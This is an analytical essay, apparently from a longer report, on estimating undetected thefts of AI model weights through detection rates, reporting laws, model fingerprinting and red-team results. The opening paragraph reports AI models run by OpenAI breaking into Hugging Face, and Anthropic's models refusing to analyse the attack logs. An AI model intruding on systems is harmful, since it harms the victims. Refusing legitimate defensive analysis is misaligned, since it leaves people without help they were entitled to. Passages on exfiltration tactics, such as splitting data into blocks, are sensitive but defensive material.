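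Logs are useful only if someone examines them and can interpret them. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI models run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had logs of the attack, but Anthropic's models refused to analyse them, so it turned to a Chinese model, GLM 5.2. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI waited ten days before telling the company that its models were responsible. The attack isn't known to have involved theft of weights, but it shows that a victim can find an intrusion and still depend on someone else to explain an important part of it.

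An employee's access to confidential files may look like normal work. According to a US indictment, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. Google found the uploads about 19 months later, when it searched his network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The stolen files were trade secrets rather than weights, but Google had evidence of the uploads in its records the whole time and looked for it only after an unrelated clue.

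Colleagues sometimes provide the clue that an employee is stealing data. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Because the figure covers only convictions, little can be learned from it about employees who were never caught.

Intelligence agencies might also find stolen weights while spying on the government or company that took them. They would have good reason to keep quiet, since an announcement could reveal how they knew. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. An agency's discovery counts towards *d*, but the case won't enter the public record unless the agency or the victim discloses it.

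### Recognising a stolen model

A developer with no evidence of a break-in could still recognise its model when someone else runs it. Models often answer the same question differently, and a developer can use those differences as a fingerprint. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes LLMmap, which sends a small set of carefully chosen questions to a service and tries to identify the exact version of the model behind it.

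Some fingerprinting methods compare models' weights or internal calculations, which the developer can do only if it obtains the suspected copy. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that "black-box" methods need only the ability to send questions and read the answers. In one version, the developer prepares questions that should draw distinctive answers from its own model and models derived from it. If enough of the suspected model's answers match, the developer treats it as a likely copy.

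*EverTracer* (2025) describes an intermediate approach in which the developer gets its model to memorise certain data in advance, then looks for signs of that memory in the suspected copy. The test requires the probabilities that the suspected model gives to individual tokens, which a thief offering the model as a service could withhold. According to the paper, researchers had not yet systematically studied attacks designed to erase the memorised data.

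A developer that finds a model matching its own may still not know how the match came about. A thief might have broken in, bribed an employee or received the file from a careless customer. The developer also has to rule out distillation, which copies a model's abilities through its outputs without taking the weights.

All these methods need some access to the suspected copy. A criminal who sells a cheap chatbot service has to let strangers send it questions, so the model's developer could test it too. A state agency can run the model on an isolated network, where the developer can't reach it.

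### LLaMA and Miqu

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had irreversibly leaked. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

In the other case, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face in January 2024. People who tried it noticed that it behaved much like the models of Mistral, a French AI company, and within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He said the file was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

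Both cases became known because someone published the copied weights. The public could learn of the copying without access to Meta's or Mistral's logs, just as it could see the stolen coins without access to Binance's computers. But neither case is known to have involved a break-in at the developer, so neither should be counted as a successful intrusion without further evidence.

Miqu also supports RAND's warning about smaller copies. Its largest version on Hugging Face had 70 billion parameters at a little under six bits each, or about 49 gigabytes in total. Someone could have transferred it in about 65 minutes at 100 megabits a second.

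A thief who wants attention or hopes to damage the developer may publish the weights. One who wants money might threaten to publish them unless the developer pays, and the developer would then learn of the theft even if the public didn't. But a thief who plans to use the model has a strong reason to do neither, because publishing the weights would give the model to every competitor, and either act would prompt the developer to investigate how the thief got in.

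### What developers have to report

A developer that discovers an intrusion may choose not to disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from discussions of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI had told its employees and board in April 2023. It didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and it didn't tell the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

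Every OpenAI employee at that meeting could have known about the breach, yet it stayed out of the news for about 15 months. Its *d* was effectively 1, but the public learned of it only because people familiar with it told a newspaper.

Since then, lawmakers and regulators have written reporting rules specifically for AI developers. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's amended RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

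| Rule | Weight thefts that developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of weights | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or removal that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California | 72 hours after confirming the incident or having good reason to believe it happened |

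Both state laws also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The injury requirement excludes ordinary silent copying. If a foreign agency copies a model and uses it for research without injuring anyone, neither state's provision on stolen weights requires a report. If the agency later uses the model in an attack that injures someone, the developer still has to discover both the theft and its connection to the injury before it can report them. The laws have separate triggers for other disasters, such as a loss of control over a model that causes an injury, but a quiet theft wouldn't normally meet those either.

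New York's rule was originally broader. According to the National Law Review's summary of the act as first signed in December 2025, developers had to report theft of weights within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. The amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's narrower wording.

The EU code comes closest to covering a theft with no visible consequences, although the developer still has to judge whether the breach is serious. The Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rule might also apply, but only if the developer is a public company and considers the theft material.

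Even a theft that meets these conditions may not become public. Reports under the EU code go to the AI Office, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2028, New York will send its governor and legislative leaders an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

California also protects certain employees who report to the authorities, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who knows only that someone copied the weights and that the company has not disclosed it might not meet either condition.

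## Whether a theft rate from the ledger should be raised for silent thefts

An analyst who wants to know how often thieves copy model weights has almost nothing to count. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The analyst might therefore borrow the rate at which thieves rob cryptocurrency exchanges, then worry that it is too low for a crime that nobody sees. The reasoning goes like this:

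1. Known thefts understate all thefts, because some thefts never become public.
2. A theft of model weights is harder to see than a theft of coins.
3. Therefore the rate from the ledger must be multiplied before it applies to weights.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. The first premise is about the list of coin thefts that the analyst counted, and the second is about thefts of weights, which were never on that list. Unseen thefts of weights therefore don't add to the number of coin thefts missing from the list.

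### Correcting a count and moving a rate

An undercount correction divides an observed count by *q*, the observation probability of the record that the count came from. For large thefts from exchanges, *q* is close to 1, so the correction is small. Suppose that trackers record 6 such thefts in 200 firm-years and that *q* is 0.95 (all the figures in this example are invented). The true number of thefts is then about 6.3, and the rate is

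6 / (0.95 × 200) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3.2% a year.

Suppose a theft of weights has only a 0.2 chance of entering the public record. Dividing 3.2% by 0.2 would give about 16% a year, or nearly 32 thefts in the same 200 firm-years. But the trackers missed only about a third of one theft, so the division would add about 25 thefts that never happened.

Low visibility reduces the number of known thefts that the analyst should expect, but it doesn't increase the number of thefts. If thieves succeed against AI developers as often as they do against exchanges, the true rate is 3.2% a year, and the public hears of thefts at a rate of 0.2 × 3.2%, or about 0.6% a year.

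If thieves became much better at deleting logs after copying, and the 0.2 fell to 0.02, the mistaken method's estimate would jump from 16% to 158% a year, or more than one theft per developer per year, even though thieves were no more active or successful than before. Better forensic tools would bring the estimate back down without stopping any thieves.

The analyst may still have good reasons to change the 3.2%. Exchanges and AI developers attract different thieves and have different defences, and allowing for this is a transfer adjustment, which changes a rate because the new setting differs from the one in which it was measured. Write *k* for the size of the adjustment. Then

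rate for weights = *k* × rate for coins.

The mistaken method amounts to setting *k* at 1 / 0.2, or 5. A *k* of 5 could be correct, but the analyst would have to argue that thieves try or succeed more often against AI developers. Invisibility might be part of that argument if it changes what thieves or defenders do.

### Counts of known espionage

Dividing by 0.2 is right when the count comes from a record that misses four cases in five. If the 6 cases were known thefts of secret designs from chip makers, again over 200 firm-years, the best estimate would be 30 thefts, or 15% a year, which is five times the uncorrected rate of 3%.

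Adjusting for silent thefts is also right for forecasts about announcements. A forecast on the website Mantic gives about a 25% chance that a major AI lab will announce a theft of its weights. If developers announce one theft in five and thefts happen independently, a 25% chance of at least one announcement corresponds to about 1.4 expected thefts, since 1 − e^(−0.2 × 1.44) is about 0.25. The forecast offers little support for the 25%, but the 0.2 belongs in this calculation because the forecast covers only announced thefts.

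The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The U.S. Needs a More Accurate Estimate of China’s Commercial Espionage* tries to adjust an estimate of losses from stolen intellectual property for undetected theft. It compares what targets of Soviet espionage knew at the time with Soviet intelligence records that later came to light, including the Mitrokhin Archive (a KGB archivist's notes) and the Venona papers (decrypted Soviet messages). The comparison gives roughly 25 undetected operations for each one the target knew about. The article multiplies $225 billion, which it describes as losses that companies detect and report, by 25 to get about $5.6 trillion a year, a fifth of US economic output.

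Comparing a spy agency's files with what its victims knew is a sensible way to estimate *q*, at least for that agency. A ratio of 25 to 1 means that victims knew of 1 operation in 26, or about 4%. The weak point is the $225 billion. The IP Commission (2017), a private bipartisan panel on intellectual property theft, reached that figure by adding $29 billion for counterfeit goods, $18 billion for pirated software and at least $180 billion for stolen trade secrets, not by counting detected losses.

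The last and largest of these is 1% of US gross domestic product. The percentage comes from a study by the accounting firm PwC and the non-profit CREATe. Passman (2014), testifying to the US Senate for CREATe, said the study relied on proxies such as fraud, corruption, copyright theft and black markets. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* criticises the figure because it was not built up from actual cases.

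That criticism also undermines the multiplication by 25. A percentage of the whole economy is a rough estimate of all trade secret theft, including undetected theft, so multiplying it corrects for the missing thefts twice. Counterfeits and pirated software contribute another $1.2 trillion to the final figure, although a ratio taken from Soviet spying has no obvious bearing on counterfeit goods. The $225 billion also covers thieves from every country, but the article attributes the whole result to China.

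The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025) is more careful. It estimates that espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in 2023–24, including the cost of security measures. The researchers write that detected cases are only a small fraction of the total, but they chose to leave out costs they couldn't substantiate, so they didn't scale the figure up and repeatedly call it an underestimate. Correcting for the undercount would have been legitimate if anyone had known *q*. Without it, the A$12.5 billion is useful as a minimum but not as a best guess.

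### Noticing a theft in time

When people say that a theft of weights is hard to see, they may mean that nobody notices it while it is happening, or that nobody finds out later. Only the first can directly change the number of successful thefts, because defenders can cut off an intruder they notice halfway through copying a model, but not one whose traces they find a year later. The 0.2 in the example is the chance that a completed theft becomes public, so it doesn't measure how many thefts defenders interrupt.

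Coin thieves have to hurry only once the coins start to move, when an alarm can lead to a freeze, so having no such deadline may not make a silent thief more likely to succeed. The Binance intruders had weeks of quiet access before the coins moved, and the freezes that followed didn't undo the theft.

So removing the alarm would have turned few failed coin thefts into successful ones. It might have attracted more thieves, because a thief who expects to keep everything has more reason to try. That would raise the rate, but no one seems to have measured the effect.

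Copying weights may be easier to interrupt because the file is so large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a simple model in which defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, so a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With an invented *p* of 1%, the thief succeeds 99% of the time if copying takes one day, 74% if it takes 30 days and 13% if it takes 200.

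The paper presents the fixed daily chance as only one possible assumption, and that assumption may overstate the thief's risk. A thief who has gone unnoticed for a month has probably found a route that nobody is watching, so the next month should be safer than the first. If the route is invisible, *p* is zero and the length of the transfer doesn't matter. An analyst therefore can't raise *k* because the copying is undetectable and also lower *k* because defenders are likely to interrupt the copying.

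How long a transfer takes depends mostly on the developer. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, describes restricting the fast connections out of data centres as the main difficulty in protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders. A developer that has restricted these connections could have a much lower theft rate than one that hasn't, so a single *k* for the whole industry would fit neither very well.

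### Warnings to everyone else

A theft on the ledger also alerts the other firms that hold coins. AsiaOne's *Crypto exchanges call for quick moves to bolster defences after Binance heist* (2026) reports that the day after the Binance theft, Coinbase said it had adjusted its systems for storing keys offline, and Kraken said it was looking for lessons to apply. The head of a third exchange, OKX, called for a real-time alert system for the whole industry. If reactions like these prevent some later thefts, they have already lowered the rate from the ledger. AI developers who never hear about each other's thefts wouldn't get that benefit.

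If public warnings prevent a third of the thefts that would otherwise happen, the rate without warnings would be 1 / (1 − 1/3), or 1.5, times as high. This alone would give a *k* of 1.5. The one-third figure is invented, and there is little evidence for any particular number.

*Crypto Country* (2023), a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, offers some historical support. North Korea used to steal from banks by hijacking SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The thefts drew heavy attention from international authorities, and banks responded by spending more on their defences. In 2017 North Korean hackers turned to cryptocurrency. Warnings may have helped to protect the banks, but cryptocurrency prices were also rising sharply that year, which gave thieves another reason to move. If the banks' improvements pushed the thieves towards exchanges,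 the total number of thefts may hardly have changed.

More recent figures are less encouraging. Rivas (2026) reports in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* that the security company CertiK tracked $268 million in losses in the month after the Binance theft, mostly from wallet breaches, the same broad kind of attack. CertiK's total for 2025 averages about $283 million a month, or roughly $160 million without the Bybit theft. So November 2026 was not an unusually quiet month, even though the industry had just had its biggest warning ever.

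This doesn't show that warnings are useless. Monthly losses vary widely, and November might have been worse without the warning. Thieves also often spend weeks inside a victim's systems before stealing, so some of the November thieves may have broken in before Binance lost anything. A warning about how intruders get in would have come too late for their victims.

### Thieves who steal only in secret

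The ledger mostly contains thefts by thieves who can tolerate being seen. North Korea's hackers, for instance, kept stealing after the FBI publicly blamed them for the Bybit theft. 38 North's *From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower* (2026) cites analysts who believe that a substantial part of the money supports the country's nuclear and missile programmes. North Korea needs the money and is already under heavy sanctions, so it has little to fear from another accusation.

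A government that trades heavily with the United States might never rob an American exchange because it has too much to lose, but it might copy an American model if it expected nobody to find out. Such thieves would hardly appear on the ledger, which is probably the best argument for a *k* above 1.

Some evidence suggests that exposure changes how states behave. In May 2014, the US government indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. The IP Commission reports that the volume of attacks may have fallen since about 2014, and that Chinese military units may have switched from blatant mass hacking to more targeted and discreet hacking, but it wasn't sure of the cause. It also quotes William Evanina, a senior US counterintelligence official, who said in November 2015 that there was no indication from the private sector that anything had changed.

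Even a clear drop in known attacks would be hard to interpret. If the hackers became more discreet, *q* fell, and known attacks would have declined even if the hackers attacked as often as before. The episode is better evidence that states try to avoid being caught than that they steal less when they expect to be caught.

Espionage was a motive in 74% of the state-sponsored data breaches that Verizon analysed, and financial gain in 28%, according to figures cited by the Australian Institute of Criminology. (Some breaches had both motives.) Hackers who wanted only information would leave nothing on a public blockchain. The true share of espionage is probably higher, since spies are harder to discover.

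Secretive thieves are also unlikely to advertise a stolen model. The Washington Times (2024) gives a second-hand account of a security official at an AI lab who overlooked this. The official saw no reason to worry about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own.

### First thefts and repeat thefts

An exchange that loses its coins tries to throw the intruder out, but if a developer doesn't notice a theft, the intruder keeps his access and can come back for the next model. The five Chinese officers allegedly did something like this, keeping access to several companies for years while they stole trade secrets.

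Staying inside raises the number of thefts per victim but not the chance that a given developer becomes a victim. As an approximation,

thefts per firm-year = chance of a first theft × average thefts per victim.

If the chance of a first theft is 3.2% a year and each intruder copies five models, the theft rate is 16% a year, which happens to match the result of the mistaken division. But over 200 firm-years, that means about 6 developers lose five models each, whereas a 16% rate with no repeat thefts would mean about 32 developers lose one model each.

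The first theft matters most to someone worried that a dangerous model will reach a hostile government at all, but later thefts also matter for judging whether a rival can keep up with each new model. Either way, the analyst has to count cryptocurrency thefts and model thefts in the same way. The two-year theft from Mt. Gox appears in most lists as one case, so it would be inconsistent to count five thefts when someone copies five models from one developer.

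Repeat thefts may also be harder than they sound. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that attackers might have only "one chance", although Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if they had many. Dean imagines China stealing the leading American model in early 2027 and the US government finding out within a month, after which the developer tightens its security, making the next theft harder. If nobody had found out, the intruder might have kept his access. No public evidence shows how often a thief of weights returns, so for now the only guide is the analogy with espionage.

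### What the thief gains

Coins are money, or close to it, so thieves don't have to build a business to make use of what they steal. Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* cites an international monitoring team that documented more than 40 North Korean cryptocurrency heists between January 2024 and September 2025, worth $2.8 billion. The average was at most $70 million per heist, or about $34 million without the Bybit theft. The thieves did have to pay launderers, and they lost some coins to freezes.

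Someone who steals weights has to find a buyer or enough chips to run the model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a thief couldn't make money by selling public access to the stolen model. Even a state such as Russia lacks the hardware and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. He makes an exception for a model that was not previously available to the public and offered an unusually good combination of price and performance. Selling access would also give the developer a chance to recognise its model.

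For criminals, then, *k* could be well below 1. Suppose a group has the skill to break into either an exchange or an AI developer, but only enough people for one operation at a time. If it wants money, it will usually choose the exchange. Recorded Future suggests that North Korea also wants more advanced models, because breaking into exchanges takes a lot of labour at every stage. But a group that wants AI to help with this work may be able to use a public model instead of stealing one.

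The argument is much weaker for an intelligence service, which doesn't need to sell anything. A state with its own data centres can use a stolen model at once. All of this is reasoning about incentives, and nobody has data on how thieves choose between stealing coins and stealing model weights.

### Choosing *k*

The evidence is so weak that *k* has to be a judgement, and the analyst should state it and give the reasons for it. One way to do this is to write *k* as the product of two ratios. The first is the number of attempts AI developers face divided by the number exchanges face. The second is the chance that an attempt on an AI developer succeeds divided by the chance that an attempt on an exchange does.

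The table applies three values of *k* to the 3.2% from the earlier example. The last column shows the chance of at least one theft among five developers over three years, assuming 15 independent firm-years.

| *k* | An assumption that would produce it | Yearly rate | Chance of a theft in 15 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Half as many attempts, each 0.6 times as likely to succeed | 0.9% | 13% |
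| 1 | Twice as many attempts, each half as likely to succeed | 3.2% | 38% |
| 3 | Twice as many attempts, each 1.5 times as likely to succeed | 9.5% | 78% |

Dividing by 0.2 would have given a 92% chance. Someone could defend that number by arguing for, say, two and a half times as many attempts, each twice as likely to succeed, and a critic could then dispute either ratio. If the only argument for the number is the chance that a completed theft becomes public, a critic has no claim about how often thieves succeed to dispute.

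A single multiplier also can't represent thieves who are missing from the ledger. If nobody ever stole coins, the ledger's rate would be zero, and so would *k* times that rate, even if spies were copying models every month. It may be better to estimate separate rates for thieves who appear in the ledger and those who don't, then add them. For instance, the kind of thieves who rob exchanges might succeed against AI developers at 0.3 times their usual rate, or 0.9% a year, while spies with no interest in coins add another 2.3%. The total is 3.2%, so *k* is 1, but only because the spies' thefts offset the other thieves' much lower success rate. The 2.3% would need evidence from outside the ledger.

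Some published models of cyber risk work from separate parts in much this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives each step of an attack a probability and an uncertainty range. In one scenario, the most likely value is 60% for gaining initial access (range 25% to 90%) and 85% for getting data out (range 70% to 90%). No step covers whether the victim finds out afterwards, so the chance of discovery can't inflate the result.

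Dean also avoids the error, because he doesn't start from a count of thefts. He takes five levels of attacker from RAND, ranging from amateurs with $1,000 to states with $1 billion, and asks which of them a developer could resist with 95% probability during an attempt lasting up to two months. Anonymous polls at security workshops informed some of his forecasts. In one, respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. These are opinions, and the people who attend such workshops may be more worried than most, but they address the right question, which is whether a theft would succeed.

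The ledger's own rate is uncertain too. With only 6 recorded thefts in 200 firm-years, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 6.9% a year, before any adjustment for the move to AI developers. Uncertainty about *k* widens the range further and can also raise the average. If an analyst thinks that values of 0.3, 1 and 3 are equally likely, the average is about 1.4, because 3 is further above 1 than 0.3 is below it. The expected rate is then 4.5% a year instead of 3.2%. Silent thefts make *k* harder to check, so they can justify a modest increase of this sort even if the analyst doesn't know whether weights are easier or harder to steal than coins.

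## How to estimate thefts that leave no trace

The lack of publicly confirmed thefts of model weights is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because thefts may stay hidden. The less likely a theft is to become public, the weaker this evidence is.

### What silence is worth

Suppose that AI developers have together gone 30 firm-years without a publicly known theft, and that *q*, the chance that a theft enters the public record, is 0.2. If thefts happen independently at a rate of *λ* per firm-year, then

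P(silence) = e^(−*q* × *λ* × 30).

If thefts occur at the ledger's rate of 3.2% a year, the expected number of publicly known thefts is about 0.19, and the chance of there being none is 0.83. At 15% a year, the expected number is 0.9 and the chance of none is 0.41. The absence of known thefts is therefore only twice as likely at the lower rate. An analyst who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67%, which leaves a one in three chance that thefts are nearly five times as common.

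If every theft became public, the chance of seeing no reports would be 0.38 at the lower rate and 0.011 at the higher one, so the absence of reports would favour the lower rate by about 35 to 1.

The difference also shows in the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of 30 quiet firm-years. That rate is about 3 / (*q* × 30), which is 10% a year if *q* is 1 and 50% a year if *q* is 0.2.

In practice the analyst doesn't know *q*. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, which still averages 0.2. The odds in favour of the lower rate drop from 2 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, because silence is also evidence that *q* is 0.02. The expected number of known thefts depends only on *q* multiplied by *λ*, so the analyst can't tell from a longer silence whether thefts are rare or hidden, and needs other information about *q*.

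### Overlapping lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works on two lists of intrusions.

Suppose an insurer knows of 40 intrusions, the police know of 30, and 20 are on both lists. The police found half of the insurer's cases. If they also found half of all the others, their 30 cases are half of the total:

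40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists contain 50 different cases, so the estimate is that both missed another 10.

If there were another 100 intrusions that nobody could have detected, neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 60, although the true number would be 160. The method estimates only how many intrusions had some chance of appearing on the lists.

An estimate from two overlapping lists can be far too low even when every intrusion has some chance of appearing on each list. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, half easy to find and half hard, and each list independently includes an easy one with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.1. Each list will have about 45 cases, with about 32.5 in common. Multiplying the list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 62. Estimating the hard cases separately would often fail too, because each list would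 contain only about five of them. About 60% of the time the lists would have no hard case in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

The lists also have to be independent. If the police copied many of their cases from the insurer and the overlap was 28, the estimate would fall to 43, only one more than the 42 cases on the lists. If the insurer mostly recorded cases involving criminals and the police mostly recorded cases involving spies, the overlap might be only 5, and the estimate would be 240.

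The method suits ransomware, which Meurs and colleagues studied in the Netherlands, because victims notice it. It can't yet estimate thefts of weights, because both lists are empty and there is no overlap to measure.

### Cases that surface late

Some hidden intrusions are eventually discovered, and the delays in older cases can help estimate how many recent intrusions will be discovered later. Epidemiologists use such reporting-delay models to account for infections that doctors report late.

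Suppose that 40% of the intrusions that eventually became public did so within a year, 70% within two years and 90% within three. If the public knows of 8 intrusions from the past year, the model predicts that 20 (8 / 0.4) will eventually become public, with the other 12 appearing over the following years.

This correction is useful when cases are missing from the list only because they are reported late. But the delays come only from cases that somebody found, so if another 200 intrusions from the same year are never discovered, the percentages don't change and the model still predicts 20.

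Very long delays cause a similar problem. The apparent theft from LuBian took more than four and a half years to become public, so a model built on three years of records would have had no example of a delay that long. Similarly, no model built on ten years of records could distinguish intrusions that take 30 years to surface from those that never do.

An analyst could use the delays before known espionage cases were discovered to estimate how many thefts of model weights remain hidden, but this method fails when there are no known thefts. If the delays implied that 40% of thefts had been discovered so far, the analyst would divide zero known thefts by 0.4 and get zero, however many were still hidden.

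### Ranges instead of a single figure

The economist Charles Manski developed a method for missing data that doesn't require a value for *q*. The analyst starts with the range of estimates consistent with the evidence, whatever the missing cases are, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

With no evidence about whether thefts occurred in the 30 firm-years, the share with a theft could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The number of thefts has no upper limit, since a thief may copy several models in a year.

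Investigators could narrow the range by determining whether a theft occurred in individual cases. Suppose that, out of 30 firm-years, they examine 12 with complete logs, find a theft in one and rule out theft in the other 11. The remaining 18 are unknown, so the share with a theft is between 1/30 (about 3%) and 19/30 (about 63%).

The analyst might now assume that developers with incomplete logs are robbed in at least as large a share of years as the others. The examined share was 1/12, so the lower end of the range rises to about 8%. If he also assumes that the share is at most three times as large, the upper end falls to about 18%. A critic can see that nearly all of the drop from 63% to 18% comes from that last assumption, and can reject it without rejecting the rest. (The calculation ignores chance variation, which would be large in a sample of 12.)

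The difficulty is in ruling out a theft, because missing or altered logs may force investigators to leave most firm-years in the unknown group.

### Testers who try not to be noticed

A red team is a group of testers who attack an organisation as a real intruder would. The testers know when they got in and what they did, so their record includes intrusions that the defenders never notice. A set of these tests can therefore directly measure *d*, the chance of discovery.

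The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published results for at least five organisations, without naming them.

| Organisation | What the defenders did |
|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, 2022 | Did not detect the team during a three-month test |
| Federal agency, 2023 | Did not detect the team in five months, after which CISA told them |
| Infrastructure operator, results published in 2024 | Found much of the activity on Linux systems, after CISA reported the flaw it had used to get in |
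| Government organisation, results published in 2026 | Received alerts but did not act on them |
| Water organisation, results published in 2026 | Isolated the first three computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes |

Only the water organisation caught the team without help, which gives an estimate for *d* of one in five, or 20%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. *q* is a different quantity, and its invented value of 0.2 matches this estimate only by coincidence.

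The 2022 organisation had what CISA called a "mature cyber posture". After the hidden part of the test, the team tried to provoke a response in 13 ways. Ten drew no reaction, including sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. In the other three cases, defenders isolated a computer that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack.

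At the federal agency, a bug in one of the testers' programs sent out 8 gigabytes in a single afternoon, and the monitoring tools did not flag the traffic as unusual. Some system administrators investigated odd network behaviour for weeks, but when CISA spoke to the security staff, it found that they knew nothing about it. The testers watched the administrators work and moved their software in response. If that investigation counts as a discovery, the share of organisations that noticed the team rises from one in five to two in five.

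CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) shows how responsible testing can spoil the measurement. The team got in through a serious flaw and reported it at once, because real attackers could have used it. The defenders then started looking for intruders and, over several weeks, cut the team back to four machines, but nobody can tell how long this would have taken without the warning. Later, a filter probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data. The team succeeded by splitting the data into 100-megabyte blocks, and the organisation cut off the machine only hours afterwards.

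The testers got in by similar methods in the two most recent tests, but the results were opposite. According to Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, thousands of false alarms at the government organisation hid the real ones. The testers could read the security staff's email and see that nobody was responding. At the water organisation, the defenders shut the testers out, and the testers had to ask insiders for access to another computer. From there they reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before the defenders caught them again, near the industrial controls. By then, a thief who wanted only business data might have had it.

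These five tests are not a random sample. CISA rarely publishes its results, and it may prefer to publish cases with many lessons, which would make defenders look worse than average. But organisations that ask for a test may take security more seriously than those that don't.

The tests also end too early to measure how likely a victim is to ever discover an intrusion. If defenders had a constant 20% chance of catching a team every three months, they would catch 59% of teams within a year. But the chance probably falls the longer a team stays hidden, so 59% may be too high. Once an intruder leaves, discovery depends on what remains in the logs. The federal agency kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days, and its analysts trusted file dates that the testers had altered.

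Regulators in the United Kingdom run similar tests on live systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of financial firms and lists poor detection of outgoing data among the common weaknesses. It groups its findings by theme and doesn't count the firms that noticed the testers, so it gives no value for *d*, though the underlying reports might.

None of these results is easy to apply to AI developers. At 8 gigabytes an afternoon, the federal agency's accidental rate, thieves would need 16 afternoons to copy the weights of a 125-gigabyte model and 125 to copy those of a one-terabyte model. A developer that limits outgoing data might notice long before then, but one with heavy customer traffic might find 8 gigabytes even harder to spot than the agency did.

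### The attackers' own files

Attackers' records also include intrusions that no victim discovered. An investigator who obtains them can check whether earlier public reports mention each victim to estimate *q*, and ask the victims what they knew to estimate *d*. This avoids the main weakness of capture–recapture, because an intrusion doesn't have to be detectable to appear in the attacker's files.

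Suppose the files list 80 successful intrusions, the victims discovered 24 of them, and 6 of those 24 became public. Then *d* is 0.3, *r* is 0.25 and *q* is 0.075. The FBI also drew on the attackers' own records to estimate that about 20% of the Hive gang's victims reported an attack.

In February 2024, someone leaked internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the police, intelligence services and military. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes many documents that list the level of access gained in each intrusion and the kinds of data exposed, but don't include the stolen data. The contracts go back eight years, and the targets include at least 20 foreign governments and territories, according to New York Times reporting cited in Semafor's *Massive leak spotlights China's use of private hackers* (2024).

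These files provide nearly all that the calculation needs, but nobody seems to have published a victim-by-victim comparison. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* found that the leak confirmed existing public research, and Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* linked the company to several hacking groups, including RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP. But researchers can know about a group without knowing about most of its victims.

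A comparison would have its own problems. Nobody has identified the leaker, who may have chosen which files to release. The documents' authenticity was still unsettled when SentinelOne wrote about them, although experts who spoke to Krebs believed they were real. As a contractor competing for government work, i-Soon also had a reason to exaggerate its access. Its hackers may be easier to catch than the team a government would send to steal a leading AI model, so their *d* may be too high for weight theft.

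US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, according to a classified budget leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (The Japan Times, *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace*, 2013). The same budget covered GENIE, a $652 million programme to place hidden software in foreign computers, routers and firewalls. NDTV (2013) reports that GENIE was expected to control at least 85,000 of these implants by the end of 2013, up from about 21,200 in 2008.

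An analyst who counted implants would get a total hundreds of times larger than one who counted operations. Neither total would be a count of thefts, because an offensive operation may aim to disrupt a system without copying anything, and one victim may have many implants.

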